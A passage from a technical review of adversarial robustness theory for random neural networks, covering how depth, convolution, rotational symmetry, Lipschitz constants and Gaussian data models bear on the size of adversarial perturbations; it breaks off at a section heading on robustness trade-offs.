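### Between a few layers and d³

Bartlett and colleagues left open how sensitivity declines at depths between those covered by their two theorems. The first theorem allows the depth to grow with d, but only about as fast as log d / log log d.

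The coin-flip argument makes this range puzzling. It gives a median estimate of 0.67 for the adversarial distance at any depth, even for a network that never changes its answer. Such a network must be almost flat overall but steep at nearly every point, with many tiny ripples. Di Lillo and colleagues describe this combination in infinitely wide ReLU networks, where the function approaches a constant as depth grows but its derivatives do not vanish. The average size of the decision boundary also stays the same at every depth. Since most very deep networks have no boundary, the few that have one must have a very large one. Experiments in *Critical Points of Random Neural Networks* (2025) are consistent with this, since the number of peaks, valleys and saddle points of ReLU networks appears to diverge.

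The angle map gives a rough idea of where a gradient step stops working. Measure the output in units of its typical size. In an infinitely wide ReLU network, a step of length t along the gradient should shift the output by about

t / (1 + Lt/(3π√d))³.

The denominator comes from multiplying the slopes of the angle map over all L layers, which gives the correlation between the gradients at the two ends of the step. For a short step in a shallow network, the denominator is close to 1 and the output shifts by the linear amount. Over longer steps, the gradient changes direction, and no step shifts the output by more than about 1.4√d/L. The median output has size 0.67, so the attack fails in about half of all draws once L reaches roughly 2√d, which is 58 layers at d = 784 and 800 layers at d = 150,528.

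Other directions are unlikely to help much, because a standard bound on the maximum of a Gaussian process limits the variation over the whole sphere to about √(d log L)/L, up to a constant. Very wide networks therefore seem to change from vulnerable to constant at a depth of around √d, up to logarithmic factors, and the d³ in the converse theorem is probably far more than necessary. The estimate also fits Bubeck and colleagues' observation that the attack needed larger inputs as they added layers.

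Finite-width networks lose sensitivity to differences between inputs faster than infinite-width theory predicts. Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, found that random fluctuations shrink the typical angle between two inputs by a further factor of about 1 − 1/m at each layer of width m. The angle therefore shrinks exponentially with depth L, rather than like 1/L as in the infinite-width limit. The difference becomes important when the depth is comparable to the width. In simulations of 5,000 networks with 256 neurons per layer, their formula matched the measured angles and the infinite-width formula did not.

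Jakub and Nica also trained 45 architectures, ten times each, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing images. Architectures with a smaller predicted angle before training tended to have lower test accuracy afterwards. Training lasted only one pass through the data, so some of the less accurate networks might have caught up with more training.

### When training changes the variances

The effect of depth after training depends heavily on how the network is initialised. In *Robustness in deep learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied an average measure of robustness for networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values. Depth improved robustness under LeCun initialisation, which gives weights a variance of 1/m, and reduced it under He initialisation. But in a ReLU network without biases, the two initialisations differ only by a constant factor in each layer, so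 before training they give the same answers and have the same adversarial distances. The contrast must therefore come from the scale of the output or from training, and is not evidence about the adversarial distance of the random network.

Mean-field theory was developed for inputs that are independent of the weights, but an adversarial perturbation depends on them. *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2023) addresses this by writing a ReLU network as f(x) = J(x)x + a(x), where J(x) contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs at x. In a very wide network, the entries of J(x) at any fixed input are independent Gaussians with variance ω^L/d. The factor ω is χ = σ_w²/2 for a plain ReLU network and 1 + σ_w²/2 for a residual network, where shortcuts add each layer's input to its output.

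This gives a limit on how far a perturbation of size ε can move the output. For a single output, the limit is εω^(L/2) when ε is measured in the ℓ2 norm and about 0.80√d · εω^(L/2) in the ℓ∞ norm. At ω = 1, these limits equal those for the random linear classifier. The limit matched the results of attacks on random networks with three layers and 40,000 neurons per layer, except for a few samples slightly above it.

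The derivation is less reliable for deeper networks because it needs the largest slope over all inputs, while the Gaussian formula describes the slope at one fixed input. The gap between Geuchen and colleagues' rigorous upper and lower bounds on that largest slope grows exponentially with depth. The limit also stays at ε for every depth when ω = 1, so it does not capture the collapse to a constant.

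Kumano and colleagues study adversarial training by adding their limit to the ordinary training loss. Reducing the limit means reducing ω, so the weight variance falls steadily during early training. A plain network that starts on the border moves into the ordered phase, and the squared gradient at its first layer shrinks like ω^L. If the network is deep and narrow, it stops learning. Greater width slows the fall in variance, and shortcuts prevent the problem by keeping ω at 1 or above.

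In Kumano and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, a plain 20-layer network with 256 neurons per layer could not fit the training data under adversarial training with ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.3, but one with 512 neurons per layer could. Ordinary training succeeded at every depth and width they tried. This supports the prediction about width and depth, but the proposed cause is less certain. In a separate experiment with 10 layers, the weight variance fell at about the predicted rate, but by less than 0.1% over 2,000 steps. It would have to fall by 60% to reduce the squared gradient by a factor of 10,000, the threshold they use for their prediction. Their theory also assumes that the weights remain independent Gaussians, and they report that some of its predictions diverge from the measurements as training continues.

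## Can vulnerability be proved from rotational symmetry alone?

The proofs for random networks described so far follow the gradient and show that it hardly changes near the input. They apply to fully connected networks, whereas many image classifiers are convolutional. Daniely proved that random convolutional networks also have adversarial examples, using the rotational symmetry of the first layer's weights instead of computing a gradient. Symmetry alone is not quite enough, because the network must also give each of its two answers to a sizeable share of inputs.

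### Rotating the input and redrawing the weights

The input to a convolutional network, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), has n positions, such as the pixels of an image. Each xᵢ is a vector of d numbers, one for each channel. A colour photograph has three channels (red, green and blue). The input has nd entries, so in this section d equals the input dimension only when n = 1, which is the fully connected case.

A convolutional layer slides a window of w neighbouring positions along the input, multiplies the contents of each window by the same weight matrix W, and then applies the activation function. Daniely assumes that the first layer is regular, meaning that rotating W does not change its distribution, as is the case for Gaussian weights. Weights drawn independently from a uniform distribution lack this symmetry, because independent entries have it only if they are Gaussian.

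We rotate an input by applying one d × d rotation U to the vector at every position, so that Ux = (Ux₁, …, Uxₙ). For a photograph, this would apply the same change of colours to every pixel. Each window then contains rotated vectors, so the output at Ux is the output at x of a network whose first-layer matrix is W times a rotation. Since that matrix has the same distribution as W, rotating the input is equivalent to redrawing the first layer.

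It follows that testing a random network at a fixed input x gives the same distribution of results as drawing a network, independently choosing a random rotation U, and testing the network at Ux. We can therefore hold the network fixed and ask what share of the rotated copies of x lie close to a copy for which the network gives the other answer. Isoperimetric inequalities answer this kind of question for Gaussian inputs, but here the randomness comes from the weights, and the data can be anything.

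### The isoperimetric inequality for rotations

The rotations of d-dimensional space form the special orthogonal group, SO(d). The distance between two rotations is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their matrix entries. Meckes, in *The Random Matrix Theory of the Classical Compact Groups*, shows that smooth functions on this group are nearly constant. If F has Lipschitz constant 1 and U is a uniformly random rotation, the results there imply

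P(F(U) ≤ mean − t) ≤ exp(−(d − 2)t²/8).

The factor d − 2 comes from the curvature of the group, which is (d − 2)/4 in every direction. Stronger positive curvature forces a smooth function to stay closer to its mean.

Daniely derives an isoperimetric inequality from this bound in a few lines. Let A be a set of rotations with probability μ, and let F(U) be ε minus the distance from U to A, or zero if that is negative. F equals ε on A, so its mean is at least εμ. At any rotation farther than ε from A, F is zero, which is at least εμ below the mean. Hence

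P(U lies within ε of A) ≥ 1 − exp(−(d − 2)ε²μ²/8).

At d = 10,000, if a set contains half of all rotations, at least 98.9% of rotations lie within a distance ε = 0.12 of it. For comparison, two random rotations are typically about 141 apart.

The distance between two rotated copies Ux and Vx is at most the distance between U and V multiplied by ‖x‖ₛₚ, the largest singular value of the d × n matrix with columns x₁, …, xₙ. Suppose each answer occupies at least a share p of the rotated copies of x. Applying the inequality to both sets shows that all but a fraction

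2 exp(−(d − 2)ε²p² / (8‖x‖ₛₚ²))

of the copies lie within ε of both answers. Because x behaves like a random copy, this fraction also limits the probability that a random network has no adversarial example within ε of x.

### Odd activations balance the answers

If every activation function is odd, like tanh, and the layers have no biases, then f(−x) = −f(x). When d is even, multiplication by −1 is a rotation, so the rotated copies of x come in pairs y and −y with outputs of opposite sign, and p is 1/2.

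This gives Daniely's first theorem. With probability at least 1 − 2exp(−τ²/32), either f(x) is exactly zero or some input with a different sign lies at a relative distance of at most

(τ/√(d − 2)) · (‖x‖ₛₚ/‖x‖).

Only the first layer has to be random. The later layers may have any width, depth and weights, as long as their activations are odd and their weights are independent of the first layer. For example, the theorem would cover a trained tanh network without biases whose first layer was replaced with fresh Gaussian weights. It would not cover a network whose later layers were trained on top of a frozen random first layer, because training makes them depend on that layer.

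With τ = 12, the failure probability is 2exp(−4.5), or about 2%. The ratio ‖x‖ₛₚ/‖x‖ is never more than 1, so at d = 10,000 the relative distance is at most about 12%. The ratio equals 1 when n = 1 or when the vectors at all positions are parallel, as in a grey image. It is smaller when the vectors point in many directions. For an input with 100 positions and independent random entries, the ratio is about 0.11, which lowers the bound to about 1.3%.

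For fully connected networks, the 12% is about five times larger than necessary. The rotated copies of x fill a whole sphere for these networks, so the exact isoperimetric inequality applies, and half-spheres are the sets that grow most slowly. A random linear classifier is therefore the most robust network the theorem covers. At d = 10,000, it has an adversarial example within 2.3% of the input's norm in 98% of draws, so every other fully connected network with odd activations is at least as vulnerable, at any depth.

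### ReLU networks need a separate argument

The rotation step does not involve the activation function, so it also works for ReLU networks. But their positive and negative outputs need not be balanced, because a ReLU network's output at −x doesn't determine its output at x. The very deep ReLU networks studied by Bartlett and colleagues usually give outputs of the same sign at every input. When that happens, p is zero and the isoperimetric bound gives no information. Odd activations rule this out, so the previous theorem can hold at any depth.

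For ReLU networks of constant depth, Daniely proves that p is at least 1/log d with probability tending to one. The proof evaluates the network on m random rotated copies of x, where m is about √(log d). If less than 1/m² of all rotated copies received one of the answers, the m samples would all get the same answer with probability at least about 1 − 1/m. So it is enough to show that both answers nearly always appear among the samples.

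At each position, the sampled copies are very likely to be at least 60° apart. Every ReLU layer brings them closer, by the same contraction that makes very deep networks constant. After a fixed number of layers, however, they are still at least a fixed distance apart. The last layer has Gaussian weights, so the m outputs are jointly Gaussian. Sudakov's inequality gives a lower bound on the expected maximum of Gaussian variables that are not too alike, and it implies that the expected largest output grows at least like √(log m). The variance of the largest output stays bounded, so this output is positive with probability tending to one. By symmetry, the smallest output is negative with probability tending to one.

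The resulting theorem requires Gaussian weights in every layer and an input with the same norm at every position. The number of channels in each layer, including the input, must grow faster than log(nd), but there is no upper limit on width. Replacing p = 1/2 with p = 1/log d multiplies the guaranteed distance by (log d)/2, which raises it from 12% to 55% at d = 10,000.

Even that figure leaves out the chance that the answers are not balanced, and the theorem proves only that this chance tends to zero. At d = 10,000, m is just 3, and in a wide, fully connected ReLU network with one hidden layer, three perpendicular inputs all get the same answer in about 40% of draws. At d = 10¹⁰⁰, m is still 15. The 1/log d value is also pessimistic, since the rarer answer occupies about a third of the copies in a typical draw of that network. The ReLU theorem is therefore useful for extending vulnerability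 to convolutional networks in principle, but its numerical estimates are not useful.

### Why colour photographs get no useful bound

The distance in both theorems shrinks as the number of channels grows, and an RGB image has only three. The odd-activation theorem excludes d = 3 because three is odd, but the main obstacle is that SO(3) has too little concentration. Rotations in three dimensions are at most 2.83 apart, and even with ε that large and p = 1/2, the lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example is negative. For inputs with parallel vectors, the theorem guarantees a perturbation shorter than the input with positive probability only when d ≥ 26.

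A simple example shows that a better proof could not remove this dependence on channels while leaving the later layers arbitrary. Take a linear first layer with a window of one position, followed by a layer that adds up the results from all positions with the same weights. The network computes

f(x) = v · (x₁ + … + xₙ),

where v has a uniformly random direction in d dimensions. If every pixel has the same colour c, the shortest change that flips the answer moves all the pixels equally. Its relative length is the absolute cosine of the angle between v and c. With three channels this is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the median relative distance is 50%, however many pixels the image has. With many channels it is about |Z|/√d for a standard Gaussian Z, which matches the theorem's dependence on d.

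Larger windows help only if they do not overlap, because each window can then count as one position with wd channels. A first layer that divides an RGB image into separate 16 × 16 patches has 768 channels per position, and with τ = 12 the bound is 43% for the least favourable inputs. If windows overlap, they share pixels, and a rotation that mixes the pixels within one window does not act as a rotation on its neighbours.

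### Existence without an attack

Daniely's theorem for odd activations covers convolutional layers, networks of any depth and discontinuous activations, none of which the gradient proofs for fully connected networks cover. But the theorem gives no method for finding the perturbation, so Montanari and Wu's objection to isoperimetric theorems on input space also applies to it.

The proof shows that the flipped input is a rotated copy of x with the same norm, so an attacker could search only small rotations. At d = 10,000, however, rotations have about 50 million degrees of freedom, and the proof doesn't identify which rotation to use.

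Daniely and Mehalel show that the gradient attack works on convolutional networks under less general assumptions. They assume a fixed number of layers, a smooth activation and a final fully connected layer with independent Gaussian weights. If no entry of the input exceeds 1 in absolute value, one gradient step of constant length flips the network's answer with probability at least 0.95. When most entries are also bounded away from zero, the size of the perturbation relative to the input is of order 1/√(nd), where nd is the total number of entries, so it shrinks as pixels are added.

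The main difficulty for Daniely and Mehalel is that a convolution uses the same weights at every position. Written as one large matrix, it has far fewer independent entries than an ordinary Gaussian matrix of that size, so the usual bounds on singular values do not apply. But convolution commutes with shifts of the input, so a Fourier transform splits the large matrix into separate blocks, one for each frequency, each with at most 2d columns. Standard methods bound the singular values of each block, and a union bound covers all the frequencies. With high probability, no layer's linear part stretches a change in its input by more than a constant factor.

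The last layer's independent weights spread the gradient over the positions, so its largest entry tends to zero as the number of positions grows. Together with the bound on stretching, this keeps the gradient nearly constant over the length of the step. The summing network in the earlier example uses the same output weights at every position rather than independent ones, which explains how its relative distance can stay at 50% while Daniely and Mehalel's bound shrinks as the number of pixels grows.

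Their theorem does not cover ReLU, though they conjecture that similar ideas would work for it. It also requires at least a constant times log n channels in every layer, including the input. For a 224 × 224 image, the proof gives its lower bound on the gradient a positive probability only when every layer has more than 2,300 channels, so the theorem does not cover RGB inputs, which have three.

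## How small can an adversarial perturbation of a random network be?

So far, theorems on random networks mostly give upper bounds on the adversarial distance. They prove that a perturbation of a certain length is enough to flip the answer, but usually not that a much shorter one would fail. Lower bounds come from a theorem about infinitely wide networks, which applies to an input fixed before the weights are drawn, and from the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change anywhere and so covers all inputs at once.

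### A lower bound in every norm

De Palma and colleagues study ReLU networks in the limit of infinite width, where the network is a Gaussian process with kernel K. Their theorem assumes that the typical size of the output at x, √K(x, x), is at least C‖x‖ for some constant C. It also assumes that the root-mean-square difference between the outputs at two inputs is at most MC times the ℓ2 distance between them. The constant M measures how steep the process is relative to its size, and equals 1 for fully connected ReLU networks of any depth.

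Suppose the entries of x have typical size 1. The theorem implies that, with high probability and up to logarithms of d, the adversarial distance is at least of order √d in the ℓ1 norm, 1 in the ℓ2 norm and 1/√d in the ℓ∞ norm. The input has norms of order d, √d and 1 respectively, so the relative distance is at least of order 1/√d in all three.

De Palma and colleagues prove the ℓ1 bound, and the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ bounds follow from it. A change with ℓ2 norm r has ℓ1 norm at most r√d, and a change with ℓ∞ norm r has ℓ1 norm at most rd. So if every successful change has ℓ1 norm at least of order √d, it must have ℓ2 norm at least of order 1 and ℓ∞ norm at least of order 1/√d.

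The random linear classifier has the same scaling, as these medians for inputs with entries of −1 and +1 show:

| Norm | Distance, d = 784 | Relative distance | Distance, d = 150,528 | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 5.7 | 0.7% | 57 | 0.04% |
| ℓ2 | 0.67 | 2.4% | 0.67 | 0.17% |
| ℓ∞ | 0.030 | 3.0% | 0.0022 | 0.22% |

The smallest ℓ1 attack on this classifier changes only the entry with the largest weight. At d = 784 it moves that entry by 5.7, far outside the range from −1 to +1. To stay in range, an attacker must change several entries, each by at most 2. In a typical draw, changing four entries is enough at d = 784, and changing about 35 is enough at d = 150,528. An ℓ1 bound of order √d therefore also limits attacks measured by the number of pixels changed, as long as the pixels stay in range. De Palma and colleagues earlier found similar behaviour for random networks that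 classify strings of bits, where the number of bits an attacker must flip scales as √(d/log d).

### From the output at x to a whole ball

To prove the theorem, De Palma and colleagues first condition on the output at x being a positive number u. The conditioned process is still Gaussian, and they split it into its mean and a random fluctuation. At a nearby point x′, the mean is u·K(x′, x)/K(x, x), which is close to u. The fluctuation is zero at x, and its standard deviation within a distance r of x is at most MCr. The answer can flip inside the ball only if the fluctuation cancels the mean at some point.

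Dudley's theorem bounds the average size of the largest fluctuation in the ball by counting how many smaller balls are needed to cover it. For an ℓ1 ball of radius r, the bound is about MCr(log d)^(3/2). The Borell–TIS inequality, a relative of the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, shows that the largest fluctuation rarely exceeds its average by more than a few multiples of MCr.

A flip is therefore likely only if u is no larger than about MCr(log d)^(3/2). Since u comes from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation at least C‖x‖, the chance of this is at most about Mr(log d)^(3/2)/‖x‖. C cancels, so the bound doesn't depend on the variances of the weights and biases. The bound is proportional to r, so halving the permitted failure rate also halves the guaranteed distance.

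The constants in the published bound are poor. For a fully connected network with d = 784 and an input of norm 28, the theorem guarantees an ℓ1 distance of 0.14 in half of all draws, about 1/40 of the median for the random linear classifier. De Palma and colleagues attribute the poor constants to Dudley's theorem and to their estimate of the covering number.

The Sudakov–Fernique inequality avoids both. Under this inequality, if one Gaussian process varies no more between any two points than another does, its expected maximum is no larger. Here the fluctuation varies no more than a random linear function with independent Gaussian weights of standard deviation MC, whose maximum over a ball is easy to compute. This raises the guaranteed ℓ1 distance from 0.14 to 3.1. In the ℓ2 norm, the chance of a flip within a distance of 0.1 is at most 8.4%, compared with 8.0% for the linear classifier, and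 the median distance is at least 0.59, compared with 0.67.

Very wide, fully connected ReLU networks are therefore hardly more vulnerable than a random linear classifier, whatever their depth. For odd activations, Daniely's symmetry argument shows that no fully connected network is more robust than the linear classifier.

De Palma and colleagues write that their results extend easily to other activations, but the constant can then depend strongly on depth. In the chaotic tanh networks described earlier, the estimated distance shrinks with depth, so any valid lower bound must shrink too.

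### Moving in a fixed direction

The same theorem allows much longer moves in a direction chosen without knowledge of the weights, such as random noise or the direction from one photograph to another. Moves of up to a constant fraction of the input's norm usually leave the network's answer unchanged, however large d is.

The proof rescales the process along the line so that its variance is 1 everywhere, then uses Rice's formula to get the expected number of zero crossings. For a fully connected ReLU network, a move of length r crosses a boundary with probability at most 2r/(π(‖x‖ − r)). When r is a tenth of ‖x‖, this bound is 7%, and the exact probability for the random linear classifier is about 3%. The contrast with an adversarial direction, where the relative distance to the boundary is of order 1/√d, therefore holds for these networks as well as for linear classifiers.

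### Convolution, pooling and the number of pixels

The theorem covers nearly any combination of fully connected layers, convolutions, shortcuts and average pooling, which merges neighbouring pixels. The architecture enters only through

M = √(pixels in the input / pixels in the last layer before the image is flattened into a list).

The guaranteed distance is proportional to 1/M, so it shrinks when pooling reduces the number of pixels. De Palma and colleagues tested several networks, including one modeled on LeNet, an early digit classifier. It has two pooling steps that each merge 2 × 2 pixels into one, which leaves one pixel in 16 and makes the guaranteed distance four times smaller than without pooling. If a network averages a whole 224 × 224 image into one pixel, the distance is 224 times smaller.

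This penalty is probably much too large. The proof's lower bound on the output of a pooling layer adds up the variances of the merged pixels but omits their covariances, which are substantial after a ReLU layer. If the image has no negative pixel values, any two pixels of a later convolutional layer have a correlation of at least 0.32, by the same arccosine formula that gives the correlation between outputs at perpendicular inputs. If the merged pixels also have similar variances, including the covariances limits the loss to a factor of about 1.8 per pooling layer, however many pixels the layer merges. In that case, heavy pooling need not make a random network much more vulnerable.

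### Experiments on random networks

De Palma and colleagues tested the scaling on a small residual network. For each input dimension, they drew 200 random networks and attacked each one on 10 random images. The images had three colour channels, with pixel values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For each norm, they ran three or four attack algorithms with various settings and kept the smallest successful perturbation.

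The median distance grew like √d in the ℓ1 norm, stayed roughly constant in the ℓ2 norm and fell like 1/√d in the ℓ∞ norm. The measurements matched these scalings well from about 100 input dimensions upwards. The pattern was the same for a LeNet-style network, a simple convolutional network and a fully connected network.

An attack can miss the nearest adversarial example, so these measurements are upper bounds on the distance and can't confirm a lower bound by themselves. They are more useful as evidence that the scaling predicted for infinite width already appears at modest widths. The fully connected network had only 100 neurons in each of its two hidden layers, and the residual network had between 32 and 128 channels.

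### A guarantee or a vulnerability?

De Palma and colleagues prove that a perturbation much smaller than ‖x‖/√d usually fails, and Bartlett and colleagues prove that, at fixed depth, a perturbation of about that size usually succeeds. These results are compatible, although De Palma and colleagues call theirs a robustness guarantee and Bartlett and colleagues present nearly the same scaling as proof that adversarial examples exist.

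Whether a random network is called vulnerable or robust depends on what the perturbation is compared with. A perturbation of relative size 1/√d is tiny compared with the input, which is why Daniely and Mehalel describe networks as suffering from such perturbations, even though they also call the distance "essentially the nearest possible". De Palma and colleagues instead compare it with the geometric limits on the robustness of any classifier with a fixed error rate. Those limits are also of order 1/√d, so by this comparison a random network is about as robust as it could be.

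That comparison is loose because the geometric limits assume spread-out inputs and usually a classifier that makes some errors, whereas the lower bound holds for any fixed input to a network that has no task. The upper bounds for random networks are a better comparison for the lower bound. The 1/√d scaling can't hold at every depth, although De Palma and colleagues call it universal, because very deep ReLU networks give nearly every input the same answer. Their lower bound remains true for such networks but is far smaller than the perturbation needed to change the answer.

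The theorem's guarantee is a probability over draws of the weights. For some draws the boundary is very close to x, so the guarantee is not a certificate for a particular network.

The guarantee extends to one idealised form of training. Suppose a randomly drawn target network determines the correct answers, and a Bayesian learner picks its network at random from those that agree with the target on the training inputs, weighted by their original probabilities. Averaged over targets, the learner's network has the same distribution as an untrained one, so the same bound applies. The assumption about the target is hard to justify, because nothing suggests that the labels of photographs resemble the output of a random network.

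### The steepest slope of a finite network

De Palma and colleagues' theorem doesn't automatically cover networks of finite width, but a bound based on the network's Lipschitz constant Λ does. The output changes by at most Λ per unit of distance, so no perturbation shorter than |f(x)|/Λ can flip the answer. This holds at every input simultaneously, although an attacker who sees the weights can look for inputs where f(x) is close to zero, which makes the bound small.

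A common way to bound Λ is to multiply the largest singular values of the layers. For the two-layer network with weights of variance 1/d, this gives about 1 + √(m/d), or 11 when the hidden layer is 100 times as wide as the input. But the true value does not grow with width. Geuchen and colleagues prove constant bounds for one hidden layer that hold for any distribution of the biases and any width that isn't very small.

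Most of the improvement comes from counting activation patterns. A ReLU network has one gradient for each pattern of active and inactive neurons. Each of the m neurons switches on or off at a hyperplane in the d-dimensional input space, which allows at most about (em/d)^d patterns. For any one pattern, the random output weights make a very long gradient extremely unlikely. Adding up these small probabilities over all patterns bounds the longest gradient by about √log(m/d). Geuchen and colleagues remove this factor by showing that patterns that differ in only a few neurons have nearly the same gradient and so don't need to be counted separately.

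For L hidden layers of width m, their lower bound is still a constant, provided that m is at least a multiple of dL² and the biases are symmetrically distributed. Their upper bound is of order

(3√2)^L · √log(em/d).

With ten layers, the first factor alone is 1.9 million, so the bounds left the effect of depth almost entirely open.

*Near-optimal estimates for the ℓp-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) removed the exponential factor and extended the bounds to other norms, but left some gaps between the upper and lower bounds. For changes measured in the ℓ1 norm, for example, the lower bound fell like 1/L while the upper bound grew with the logarithm of the width. A revised version from October 2026, *Optimal estimates for the ℓp-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, closed these gaps for networks without biases.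 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra suggested the new approach to the lower bound and drafted a proof, which Dirksen and colleagues checked and rewrote.

In the ℓ2 norm, the Lipschitz constant is of order √log(eL), where L is the number of hidden layers, so it does not depend on the width and barely depends on the depth. Going from one hidden layer to ten raises this expression by a factor of only 1.8. The theorem requires a width of at least a constant times dL⁶ log(eL). Even if that constant is 1, the required width at d = 784 is about 85,000 neurons per layer for two hidden layers and 2.6 billion for ten.

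The result also narrows the gap in Kumano and colleagues' analysis of adversarial training. For wide ReLU networks without biases, the largest slope exceeds the slope at a fixed input by at most a constant times √log(eL) in the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

Biases weaken the upper bound. The lower bound stays the same for any biases, because far from the origin the network behaves almost like its bias-free version. For typical symmetric random biases, the upper bound in the ℓ2 norm is of order √L + √log m. Without biases, the gradient depends only on the direction of the input, so the proof only has to cover a sphere. With biases, it has to cover a ball whose radius grows exponentially with L. Nobody has shown whether the slope grows as much as the upper bound allows.

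For smooth activations, Evangelidis and Krahmer (2026), in *Width Independent Bounds for the Local Lipschitz Constant of Deep Neural Networks*, prove an upper bound that likewise does not grow with width but does grow exponentially with depth. Some exponential growth is unavoidable in a bound that covers chaotic networks, because their gradient at an ordinary input already grows exponentially with depth.

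### The worst input and a typical input

The largest slope over all inputs need not resemble the slope at an input fixed in advance, and how far they differ depends on the norm. For wide ReLU networks without biases, scaled so that an input of norm √d gives an output of order 1, the results of Dirksen and colleagues are, up to constants:

| Norm of the change | Slope at a fixed input | Largest slope over all inputs |
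|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | √(log d / d) | √log(eL) |
| ℓ2 | 1 | √log(eL) |
| ℓ∞ | √d | √(d log(eL)) |

The steepest point is only slightly steeper than a typical one in the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, but it is steeper by a factor of about √(d/log d) in the ℓ1 norm. Excluding any effect of depth, this factor is roughly 11 at d = 784 and 112 at d = 150,528.

The difference comes from the number of places where a network can be steep. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget uses all of it on the most sensitive entry. At a fixed input, the slope along any one entry is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√d, and the largest of d such slopes is about √(log d / d). But across all inputs, there are exponentially many points where the slope along that entry takes nearly unrelated values. For L layers, the proof uses about exp(d log(eL)) points, up to a constant in the exponent, spaced about 1/L apart on the sphere.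 The largest of N independent Gaussians is about √(2 log N) standard deviations, so the steepest slope is of order √d · √log(eL) · 1/√d, or √log(eL).

At such a point, a single entry of the gradient is as large as the whole gradient's usual ℓ2 length. This increases the length by only a moderate factor, because the length is usually of order 1 already.

For shallow networks, the lower bound on adversarial distance given by the Lipschitz constant is therefore close to the best possible in the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, but far too low in the ℓ1 norm. When the output is of order 1, it guarantees an ℓ1 distance of order 1, whereas De Palma and colleagues prove a lower bound of order √d, up to logarithmic factors, for most inputs to an infinitely wide network. The network does have steep regions, but they are usually too far from a given input to help an attacker limited to small ℓ1 perturbations.

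Geuchen and colleagues treat a large Lipschitz constant as a sign that adversarial examples exist. Very deep random ReLU networks are an exception. Their outputs have many small fluctuations, and their Lipschitz constant grows slowly with depth, but most of these networks give the same answer for every input.

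## What do Gaussian data models show about learning a robust classifier?

Random networks have not learned anything, so theorems about them can't show whether more data or a different training method would make a classifier robust. The two-class model of Schmidt and colleagues does include a learner. Its inputs have the form

x = yθ + σz,

where y = ±1 is the label, z is a standard Gaussian vector in d dimensions, and σ determines how much the two clouds overlap.

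### The error of a linear classifier

A linear classifier answers with the sign of w·x, so it is right when y(w·x) is positive. Here y(w·x) is Gaussian with mean w·θ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, which gives an error rate of

Φ(−w·θ / (σ‖w‖₂)).

An attacker who may change x by at most ε in the ℓ2 norm does best to move it along w towards the wrong side, which lowers y(w·x) by ε‖w‖₂. In the ℓ∞ norm, the best attack is the gradient-sign step, which lowers it by ε‖w‖₁. The robust error is therefore

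Φ(−(w·θ − ε‖w‖₂) / (σ‖w‖₂)) for ℓ2,

Φ(−(w·θ − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂)) for ℓ∞.

*Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, 2020) proves the general version for any ℓp norm and for correlated noise.

In the ℓ2 formula, ‖w‖₂ cancels from the attacker's term, leaving ε/σ for every classifier, so the most accurate linear classifier is also the most robust. In the ℓ∞ formula, the attacker's term depends on ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which is large when the weights are spread over many entries, as happens when w contains noise.

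For example, let d = 784 and σ = 3, and let every entry of θ be +1 or −1. The learner averages yx over n training examples and uses the result as w, which equals θ plus noise of size 3/√n in each entry. In a typical draw the error rates are:

| Weights | No attacker | ℓ2 attacker, ε = 3 | ℓ∞ attacker, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 1 example | 0.16% | 2.6% | 51% |
| Average of 4 examples | below 0.0001% | 0.0015% | 1.5% |
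| Average of 10 examples | below 0.0001% | below 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| θ itself | below 0.0001% | below 0.0001% | below 0.0001% |

The ℓ∞ attacker defeats a classifier that is right 99.8% of the time by changing each entry by about an eighth of its typical size, although a nearly perfect robust classifier exists.

### Why robust learning needs more examples

Schmidt and colleagues set the norm of θ to √d and let σ grow like d^(1/4), which is about the most noise at which a learner can reach 1% error from one example. They prove that the averaging learner also reaches 1% robust error against an ℓ∞ attacker, for ε up to 1/4, once n is at least a constant times ε²√d.

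The √d factor follows from the formula above. When noise dominates the weights, ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8dσ/√n, while w·θ stays close to d. The attack succeeds if ε‖w‖₁ exceeds w·θ, so the learner needs n to be more than about 0.64ε²σ². Since σ² grows like √d, the required n does too for fixed ε.

No other learning algorithm can do much better. If n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d, every algorithm has an expected robust error of almost 1/2, which is no better than always predicting the same label. For the proof, Schmidt and colleagues draw θ from a standard Gaussian. Given the training data, the best guess for θ is a vector m whose entries have typical size √(n/(σ² + n)). New inputs with label +1 then follow a Gaussian centred at m, and those with label −1 follow the same Gaussian centred at −m. The attacker subtracts m from the first and adds it to the second. Both classes now have the same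 distribution given the training data, so no classifier built from those data can separate them.

This attack works if no entry of m exceeds ε. It doesn't depend on the classifier, so the same perturbation fools every model trained on those examples. The entries of θ are of order 1, so the attack preserves most of the true difference between the classes, and someone who knew θ could still classify the perturbed inputs.

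The lower bound becomes useful only in very high dimension. At d = 150,528 and σ = 12.9, one example gives an ordinary error of 1%. For ε = 0.4, the bound shows that every learner with one example has a robust error of at least 48%, but it is too weak to be useful for two examples. The averaging learner needs about 30 examples to bring its robust error down to 1%.

Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on image datasets of different sizes. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network fitted the training images even under attack, but its accuracy on new images was 47% with an attack and about 87% without one. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy stopped improving with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. These results support the general claim that robustness needs more data, but they do not test the √d rate, because the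 experiments varied the number of examples and not the dimension.

### A trade-off that more data cannot remove

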